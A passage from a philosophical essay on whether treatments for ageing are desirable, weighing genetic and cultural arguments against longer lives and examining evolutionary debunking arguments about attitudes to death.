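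The individuals in the model also breed in every generation until they die, so the oldest keep adding offspring with outdated genes. Women stop having children at around 50, and a woman who lived to 160 without having more would add nothing to the gene pool after that. The simulated individuals also can't learn, wear warmer clothes or invent a vaccine, as people can. The immortals in the model die out because mortals outcompete them, but humanity has no rival species of mortal humans.

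### How much would genetic change slow down?

The rate at which selection changes a human trait depends on when people have children, and only indirectly on how long they live afterwards. Biologists estimate it with the breeder's equation:

*change per year = heritability × strength of selection ÷ generation length*

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that parents reliably pass on. The strength of selection is how far the average parent differs from the average person, and generation length is the average age of parents when their children are born. If a trait has a heritability of 0.4 and parents are 0.1 standard deviations above average, the trait will rise by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.13 per century if people have children at 30 on average. The rate per century halves if they wait until 60, but it stays the same if they live to 160 and still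 have their children at 30.

Mitteroecker (2026), in *Genetic variance in reproductive timing contributes to trait evolvability*, extends the equation to populations whose members differ genetically in when they reproduce, and argues that these differences help traits evolve. The timing of births is central here too.

*Second-order selection against the immortal*, an essay cross-posted to an online forum, imagines humanity splitting over a pill that stops ageing. The Immortal Imperium takes it and mostly gives up having children to avoid overcrowding, while the Horde of Death refuses it and has a new generation every 30 years or so. According to the essay, the Horde may eventually win because it can adapt to a warmer climate or a new way of life. The essay's best evidence comes from Richard Lenski's experiment, which has followed the same lines of *E. coli* bacteria since 1988. Some early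 mutants grew more slowly than their rivals but were more likely to acquire further useful mutations, and their descendants took over.

That shows evolvability can decide a long contest, but the takeover took a few thousand generations, which for humans would be more than 50,000 years. The essay's critics also pointed out that ageless people could have children at 20 like everyone else and go on having them for centuries. The essay's writer conceded that the argument wouldn't really apply if the ageless had children only while young. Another critic thought that people willing to take such a pill would probably also accept genetic engineering, so the Imperium could copy any useful mutation that arose in the Horde.

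Infection is a better reason for concern. One reader compared ageless people with cultivated bananas, which reproduce without sex and so give parasites a fixed target. But bananas are vulnerable largely because they are so alike. People who stopped ageing would keep all the genetic variety they have now, so some might survive a plague that killed others. Selection can take thousands of years to spread even a very useful mutation, which is too slow to protect us from anything that could wipe us out this century. Medicine works far faster. Researchers had vaccines against Covid-19 within a year of identifying the virus.

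The genetic argument would also count against practices we accept. Vaccines weaken selection for natural resistance by saving children who would have died of measles or smallpox. Low birth rates reduce the number of new mutations, and having children later slows genetic change, as the breeder's equation predicts. If average parental age rises from 25 to 30, the yearly rate falls by a sixth. Yet we don't urge couples to have children sooner for the sake of the gene pool, and refusing children vaccines to keep selection strong would be monstrous. A defender can correctly reply that vaccines do far more good by saving lives than harm by weakening selection, but must then weigh treatments for ageing in the same way.

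### What happens when a star scientist dies?

The cultural half of Gyngell's argument is more plausible, because ideas change within a lifetime and powerful people can hold them back. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Elon Musk has applied this idea to society, saying that when people get old "they don't change their mind, they just die". *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, an essay that quotes a version of this remark, replies that such arguments are factually mistaken.

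Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares the content of papers to sort the research around each scientist's recent work into 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

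After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the rise had offset the fall. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield and drew on different earlier work. Their papers were unusually influential, and the number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent. Few of the stars had sat on funding panels or edited journals, so the prospect of challenging an eminent person seems to have been enough to keep outsiders away.

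This is good evidence that dominant people can hold a field back, but weaker evidence that *old* people do. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age. The people who moved in were outsiders, but not necessarily a new generation. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies gave little support to the belief that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

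The deaths didn't increase total scientific output either. The newcomers published no more overall than before, so their work in the dead star scientist's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The economists call the implications for social welfare "ambiguous", since a leader who keeps others out may also help a young field develop. We also can't learn from the study what the dead scientists would have discovered with another thirty healthy years.

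### Making room without dying

If fields stagnate because one person dominates them, that person could step aside without dying. Universities could appoint laboratory heads for fixed terms, funders could reserve grants for people entering a field from outside, and countries could limit the terms of judges and legislators. Such rules might even work better than waiting for leaders to die. Azoulay and colleagues found signs that, after a star scientist died, newcomers were slower to enter the field where the star's collaborators controlled much of the funding. A leader's influence can therefore survive their death, but a limit on how much one network may control would address it.

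Moral progress is harder to protect in this way. No democracy would set a term limit on voting, and if people form their moral views when young and rarely revise them, an electorate of 150-year-olds might resist reforms that their great-grandchildren thought obvious. This is probably the strongest part of Gyngell's case. But a long-lived electorate might also remember wars and dictatorships that younger people know only from books, and it would have to live with the long-term results of its decisions. Many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote while average life expectancy was doubling. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the gain came from saving children, which did little to keep the old in power longer, but it does show that longer average lives needn't stop moral change.

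### How large would the loss have to be?

Suppose a treatment raised the average life from 80 years to 100, with all the extra years healthy. If birth numbers stayed the same and every later generation benefited, people would live a quarter more years in total for as long as humanity lasted. A fall in humanity's chance of survival would cancel this gain if

*100 × (1 − r) = 80*

where *r* is the proportion by which that chance falls. The answer is 20 per cent. If we count only people alive today, and suppose they have 40 years left without the treatment and 60 with it, the answer is a third. Four generations of slightly slower genetic change could hardly make that much difference to our survival in the next century.

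If people have fewer children to keep the population steady, longer lives add nothing to the total number of years lived, because the same number of years goes to fewer people. That leaves no gain to weigh against a greater risk of extinction. The case for treatment would have to rest on sparing people decline and on the claims of those who already exist and want to go on living. Someone who cares only about the total number of years would need much less evidence of danger before objecting.

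The harm from slower moral progress is hard to quantify, but an example gives some idea of the scale. Suppose older voters delayed by ten years the end of an injustice that killed a million children a year, each of whom lost 70 years of life. The delay would take away 700 million years of life. A treatment that postponed 40 million deaths a year, about two-thirds of the world's total, by 20 years each would add 800 million years of life annually, more in one year than the whole delay took away.

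A permanent loss could change the result. A dictator who never grew old might keep a country in fear for centuries, and dictators ignore term limits. Many fall long before old age would have killed them, but some don't, and a single regime that nobody could remove might do more harm than many extra years of life could make up for. This is a reason to build institutions that can remove dictators, and perhaps to be more careful about indefinite life spans than about an extra twenty years. There would be some time to prepare, because even if a complete cure for ageing appeared tomorrow, someone who is 80 now wouldn't turn 150 for another seventy years.

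## Explaining a moral intuition and justifying it

Most people's views of ageing start from feelings rather than from weighing extra years of life against risks such as longer dictatorships. Callahan, for example, described mourners who found the death of his infant child tragic and the death of his mother at 86 sad but acceptable. People who want to live much longer also start from a feeling, because they don't want to die. Evolution may help explain both feelings, but whether that gives us a reason to trust or distrust them is a separate question. People on both sides have been quick to explain away the feelings they don't share.

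### Causes and reasons

A woman believes that her train leaves at 9.15. If she read the time on the timetable, the cause of her belief is also a good reason for it. If she dreamed the time, the dream explains her belief but doesn't justify it. The train may still leave at 9.15, and she can check.

Feelings about death have causes too, and evolution could be one of them. An ancestor who took great risks to save a child often saved someone who would go on to have children, while one who did the same for an old mother saved someone who would have no more, though she might still help with her grandchildren. Selection could therefore have made us more desperate to protect the young, and that might be why we grieve for them differently. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues, roughly, that we see the death of our offspring as a horror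 and not as something to seek because creatures with that attitude left more descendants.

If this is true, it explains why the mourners felt as they did, but selection would have produced the same feelings whether or not the old woman's death was less bad than the baby's. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer likewise thinks evolution explains much of morality, including the duties we feel towards relatives, but denies that the explanation justifies any of it.

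The explanation also fits the facts only roughly. If our grief followed the number of children a person was still likely to have, we would feel the death of a healthy woman of 55 much as we feel a death at 86, and we would mourn an infertile man of 25 less than his fertile brother. But most people call the woman's death premature and mourn the brothers equally. Perhaps selection gave us only a crude sensitivity to age, or perhaps the woman could have helped raise her grandchildren for many years. But our feelings also seem to respond to how many good years a person has lost. That is a sensible thing to care about however we evolved, so our grief may be justified as well as explained.

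### When an origin discredits a belief

Karl Marx suffered from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing, and someone has suggested that it was the source of his views on alienation. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses the case to illustrate the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. To show that Marx was wrong about alienation, critics have to find a flaw in his reasons, whether or not his disease influenced his views.

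Some origins do matter, though. Nobody should trust a belief formed by tossing a coin. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that produces this belief. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but if the pill is the only reason you hold the belief, you should stop relying on it until you have looked the matter up. Joyce thinks natural selection has done something similar with morality. On his view, we would have our moral beliefs even if nothing were right or wrong, because they helped our ancestors whether or not they were true.

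Kahane sets out the general form of such arguments, which philosophers call debunking arguments.

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief (the causal premise).
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth about the matter (the epistemic premise).
3. Therefore the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

An evolutionary debunking argument concerns a belief about what is good or right, and the belief rests on an intuition that natural selection explains.

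Showing that a belief evolved isn't enough to debunk it. Harvard lecture notes on Joyce's argument (2022) compare moral judgements with mathematical ones. We presumably evolved to make mathematical judgements because they improved our ancestors' fitness, but it doesn't follow that we make them regardless of whether they are true. An ancestor who saw three wolves enter a wood and two come out was better off knowing that one was still in there, and subtraction helped because it gave the right answer. A debunker therefore has to show that moral beliefs helped our ancestors in some way that didn't depend on the beliefs being true.

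Kahane adds that the causal premise must rule out better influences on the belief. Marx's illness may have drawn his attention to alienation, but he then found good arguments about it. Callahan's feelings at his mother's funeral may likewise have led him to his view of old age, but he went on to argue about work, retirement and the prospects of the young, and his opponents have to answer those arguments.

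Even a successful debunking shows only that a belief lacks support, not that the opposite belief is true. If evolution fully explained why we accept death at 86, we would lose one reason for thinking it acceptable, but we would not have learned that it was a tragedy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is usually neutral about whether the attitude is justified. He made an exception for the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. The explanation undermines that argument because we would all have the attitude whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, since some beliefs about value rest only on intuition. But Parfit's exception is enough to create a problem for Callahan. According to Ingemar Patrick Linden's *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*, Callahan thinks a full life is possible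 by 65 and death after 80 is "tolerable". He bases this on a "persistent pattern of judgment in our culture and others". If that pattern would have arisen whether or not 80 years were enough, its persistence isn't evidence that they are.

### How far the doubt spreads

Street argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anybody's attitudes. She lists judgements that people make in almost every culture and that selection would have encouraged. The first is that we have a reason to do whatever promotes our survival. A creature that believed the opposite would have tended to die early. If we had evolved like social insects, we might value our own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. Members of such a species would need little persuading to accept Kass's argument that the old should make way for the young.

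Street then asks realists how natural selection is related to the moral truth, and argues that either answer gets them into trouble.

- If there is no relation, we are like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide the course. Our values might be correct, but only by an extraordinary stroke of luck.
- If there is a relation, it is presumably that ancestors who could recognise moral truths survived better for it. Street thinks there is a simpler and clearer explanation. Judging that we ought to return a favour helped our ancestors in the same way as pulling a hand away from a hot surface, by making them respond usefully. The judgement didn't have to be true to have that effect.

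A realist may hope that we can correct evolution's influence on our values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can judge some of our values only by relying on others, so if selection distorted all of them, the values we rely on would be distorted too. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that moral reflection isn't independent of evolutionary influence. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues, more hopefully, that if there are good moral reasons and we sometimes recognise them, a purely scientific account of our moral beliefs will be as incomplete as an account of our mathematical beliefs that left out our grasp of mathematics.

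Street gives up realism, but she doesn't conclude that nothing matters. She holds that what is valuable depends on what we value, or would value after reflection. On that view, there is no independent truth that our evolved values could fail to match, so a value's origin doesn't count against it. Kahane points out that debunking arguments therefore work only against people who believe in objective values, which many debunkers overlook.

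Singer uses debunking more selectively. Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to save the five by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Some philosophers explained the difference by saying that we mustn't use a person merely as a means. But most people also approve of diverting the trolley onto a loop where the stranger's body will stop it, which also uses him as a means.

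The psychologist Joshua Greene looked for the cause of the difference instead of a principle to justify it. He scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. The minority who approved of harming someone in this way to save more people took longer to answer. Singer's evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors could kill only at close quarters, so we inherited a strong aversion to shoving people to their deaths and none to throwing switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that we should stop looking for a principle to justify the difference and rely on reasoning instead.

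Singer thinks we can reason our way from concern for relatives and friends to concern for everyone. Kahane doubts that this reasoning escapes evolutionary debunking. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody tells the man that his own grass is nothing special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives, it also discredits any wider concern we derive from it. The beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by selection, and Singer's ethics depends on them. Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will overturn far more than its users intend, perhaps including our present attitudes to health and death.

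Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can debunk one moral belief without endangering the rest. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) explains that if critics like Kahane are right, philosophers should give up such selective arguments altogether, including a familiar one against the belief that incest is always wrong. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, tries to separate the judgements that evolutionary influence undermines from those it doesn't, drawing on a distinction between folk and theoretical thinking that scientists also use.

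### Two replies from realists

David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that moral truths didn't cause our moral beliefs and that our beliefs don't create the truths. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set both, and Enoch looks for something that could play the part of that person. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, calls it a third factor. The explanation goes roughly like this:

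1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures whose values led them to do what helped them survive.
3. Those creatures therefore came to think well of things that promote survival.
4. Since survival is good, many of their beliefs about value are true.

On this account, the wish to go on living is justified. But Enoch's premise allows reproductive success, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, to replace survival as the good. If reproductive success were the good, our milder concern for people past childbearing might be justified instead. So might the male honey bee's death in mating, which is a strong reason to prefer the survival version. But we prefer that version because we already believe that a creature's own life matters more than its number of descendants, and Street would say that this belief is among those in question.

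Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, turns that complaint against the debunkers. To show that evolution misled us, they must show that the moral beliefs it encouraged differ from the true ones. We can do this for racism, since suspicion of people who look different may have helped our ancestors, but we know that racial discrimination is wrong. Debunkers who set aside every moral belief can't make this comparison, because for all they know morality is about throwing ourselves off cliffs. If they let us keep some moral beliefs, we can use them to argue that evolution led us to many true ones.

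Vavova concludes that a debunking argument becomes weaker as it becomes more ambitious, because it leaves us fewer beliefs to judge with. Her example of a good one starts from an experiment in which employers favoured applicants with stereotypically white names over applicants with identical CVs and stereotypically black names. We already think a name is irrelevant to a job, so the result gives employers a reason to distrust their impressions, and an evolutionary explanation of the bias would add little.

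The evolutionary history of the incest taboo also suggests where to look for a mistake, as with unrelated people who grew up together, but we still rely on a moral belief about harm to identify it.

Recent work hasn't ended the dispute. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, rejects the reasons Joyce gives in his newer book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, for thinking that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs. Guzmán's (2026) doctoral dissertation covers debunking arguments and Street's dilemma. In *Good as Usual*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the idea that we know many moral truths. Clarke-Doane (2026) replies in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if we do, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. If that is right, a woman could be certain that her death at 86 would be bad and still have to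 decide whether to take a drug that might prevent it.

### What people say about living longer

Any debunking argument depends on an empirical claim about what causes a belief, so it matters where people's attitudes to ageing come from. Surveys at least show what the attitudes are. In 2013 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of those asked, 56 per cent said they wouldn't want the treatments and 38 per cent said they would, although about two-thirds thought most other people would want them. Linden reports from the same survey that 69 per cent gave an ideal life span of between 78 and 100 years. The average was about 90, and only 4 per cent wanted more than 120.

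The writer David Ewing Duncan got different answers from the audiences at his talks on biotechnology, about 30,000 people in all. He asked them to imagine breakthroughs in anti-ageing medicine and choose from four lifespans. According to Linden, around 60 per cent chose 80 years, 30 per cent chose 120, almost 10 per cent chose 150 and fewer than 1 per cent chose to live forever. About 40 per cent wanted at least 120 years, compared with a few per cent in the Pew survey. People who attend talks on biotechnology are unusual, and anyone who wanted 95 years had to pick 80 or 120. But the gap also suggests that many people have no firm view and are influenced by the options they are given.

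People who reject life extension may also be imagining extra years of poor health. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* mentions a suggestion that some of Pew's respondents expected those years to bring the illnesses that old Americans have today. In 2016 Yaniv Donner and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans how long they would like to live, with and without a guarantee of good health. With the guarantee, most wanted to reach 120 or more. Much of the apparent acceptance of a short life may therefore be a reasonable fear of a long decline, which a successful treatment for ageing would postpone.

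This can't be the whole explanation, because Linden's students and acquaintances told him that they had made peace with death itself, and many of them didn't believe in an afterlife. Linden calls this attitude the "Wise View" and finds it throughout our culture. The Roman poet Lucretius gave most of the arguments people still use for it, including that life becomes boring and that we must yield to the next generation. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a snake steals the plant of eternal life while the hero is bathing. Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, thinks nothing is worse than death.

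Linden thinks the Wise View is false. The stories can't show that it is false, since a culture can repeat something true for four thousand years, but they do suggest an alternative to the evolutionary explanation. If we learned from books and funerals that a death at 86 is fitting, natural selection may have contributed little to that intuition.

### The "pro-aging trance"

De Grey has a psychological explanation. Scientists long regarded ageing as far too complex to postpone, so it made sense for people to convince themselves that it was all for the best and stop thinking about it. He calls the result the "pro-aging trance" and describes arguments in favour of ageing as a crutch. In an earlier paper, *Life extension, human rights, and the rational refinement of repugnance* (2005), he predicted that once we broke out of the trance we would be ashamed of having taken so long.

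This fits Kahane's form well. People believe that ageing is acceptable because the belief consoles them, and a belief can console us whether or not it is true. The philosopher Iskra Fileva makes a similar diagnosis, without the insult, in her 2026 essay *Should we want to die?* She suspects an "adaptive preference", the tendency to think that what we can get is better than what we can't. She also notices that people who call a longer life undesirable often complain that only the rich will be able to afford it. She argues that the price would bother no one if a longer life were really undesirable.

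But the explanation applies only to people who accept ageing because it consoles them. De Grey admits that the defenders of ageing sincerely believe their arguments, and comforting somebody doesn't make an argument unsound. Beliefs on his own side can be explained in the same way. A person who is terrified of dying has a strong motive to believe that a cure is near, and de Grey has written that he expects many people alive today to live to a thousand. Kass, whom Linden quotes, has called the wish to prolong youthfulness "childish and narcissistic". Each of these explanations may be true of some people, but none of them shows whether a longer life would be good.

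De Grey has a further difficulty, because he accepts Kass's view that a gut feeling is evidence about right and wrong. If so, the common feeling that a death at 86 is acceptable is some evidence that it is. He answers that we should compare our feelings and give up those that conflict with our deeper values. He thinks we will then give up our acceptance of ageing, because it conflicts with our belief in saving lives and our dislike of discrimination. This is a moral argument, and a better one than his claim that people who accept ageing are in a trance.

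Supporters of the diagnosis sometimes cite terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the knowledge of death by clinging to their culture's beliefs and values. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had just written about their own deaths became keener on an author who praised the United States and more hostile to one who criticised it. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that they had tried to repeat the result with about 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and found no such effect, even where supporters of the theory had helped to design the study. People may still console themselves about death in other ways, but the 1994 experiment is poor evidence that they do.

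In *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, Richard Faragher, who studies the biology of ageing, suggests that because doctors class ageing as "natural" and disease as "abnormal", people see no reason to treat ageing, and some come to think that treating it would be wrong. Worn-out cells contribute to both wrinkles and heart disease, for instance, but only heart disease counts as something to cure. Faragher offers this as a hypothesis and concedes that the word "natural" doesn't always have this effect. Impotence, for example, is a common change of later life, but there is no serious campaign to ban Viagra.

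Experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues, published in 2004, suggest that the word "natural" does have some power. Many Americans preferred natural products to artificial ones, and most of them kept the preference when told that the two were equally healthy. More than half kept it even when told that the two were chemically identical, so they valued naturalness for its own sake. But the preference was weaker for medicines than for foods. A patient who insists on natural yoghurt may readily take a synthetic drug, so calling ageing natural could put people off the idea of treatment more than it puts them off an actual pill.

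Fileva thinks a rule of thumb that favours the natural might explain two attitudes that seem to conflict. People tend to say that we should accept death, but many of them also object to anyone choosing to die on a particular day. Both attitudes leave the timing of death to nature. She sees some wisdom in the rule, because our minds may not suit a life of several centuries, but she thinks it justifies only caution and becomes a superstition if held too rigidly.

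### Two feelings compared

Fileva's main argument is about how long a life people think is fair. If we had evolved to live for thousands of years, like bristlecone pines, we wouldn't think it greedy to want a thousand years. If we had evolved to live for a few months, like many mice, a wish for 80 years might have seemed terribly selfish. Our sense of a fair span depends on the span we happen to have, which is a good reason to distrust the idea that about 80 years is the right length for a human life. It doesn't discredit the thought that an 86-year-old has had more years than most people get, which might still matter if a treatment were scarce.

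But a similar argument applies to the wish not to die.

| | "Her death at 86 is acceptable" | "I don't want to die" |
|---|---|---|
| Possible evolutionary cause | Ancestors who favoured the young left more descendants | Ancestors who avoided death left more descendants |
| Other possible causes | Present life spans, stories, consolation | Love of particular people, unfinished plans |
| Would we feel it even if it were a bad guide? | Probably | Almost certainly |
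| Reasons that might support it | She had a long life, and others need their turn | I would lose years that I would value |

Evolution explains our wish to stay alive better than it explains our acceptance of ageing. The wish to stay alive is obviously useful to an animal, whereas our attitude to an old woman's death might owe more to culture. Kahane quotes Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who argue that evolution encourages us to think we have a special reason to care about our own deaths, and that it "aims at fitness, not truth". Anyone who dismisses the acceptance of ageing as a leftover of natural selection therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the wish to live.

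One answer is that a wish, unlike a belief, can't be false, so someone who wants another year of life needn't prove that they are right to want it. This works as long as they ask nothing of anyone else. A campaigner who wants governments to fund research has to claim that it is bad for people to die when they want to live, and that claim is a belief with its own evolutionary explanation.

Another answer, based on Enoch's argument, is that if survival is good, the wish points us towards something good. However, Kass could assume that the succession of generations is good and say the same of our acceptance of death in old age, so each premise justifies the feeling that its supporter already has.

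Vavova's advice is more useful. We can keep most of our moral beliefs and test the feeling on cases, instead of asking where it came from. Suppose the woman of 86 dies because a nurse gives her the wrong drug. Her family wouldn't find this death acceptable, though she is just as old. Or suppose a cheap and safe treatment would have given her ten more good years and her doctor kept it from her. Few people would tell the family that she had had a good innings. Perhaps we accept an ordinary death at 86 because nobody could have prevented it. If so, the feeling gives us little reason to withhold a treatment once one exists.

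The wish to live is also a poor guide, in some cases, to whether someone has a reason to go on living. Fileva recalls Elina Makropulos, a character created by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. After more than 300 years, Elina is so bored that she laughs when somebody burns the formula for her long life, yet she is still afraid to die. Her fear has outlasted anything that made her life worth continuing, as we might expect if selection gave us the fear regardless of how our lives were going. To learn whether she has a reason to go on, we would have to consider what the next year would be like for her.

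We can ask the same question about the woman of 86. Callahan and de Grey agree that pain, frailty and dementia are bad. A debunker could offer an evolutionary explanation of that belief too, but neither man disputes it, so each can use it in arguing with the other. They disagree about whether it is bad when an old person dies peacefully after a good day. De Grey remarks that people who were enjoying life until last night might, if we could ask them, hesitate to agree that dying in their sleep was no bad thing. Some of Callahan's elderly friends might say that they had had enough of life.
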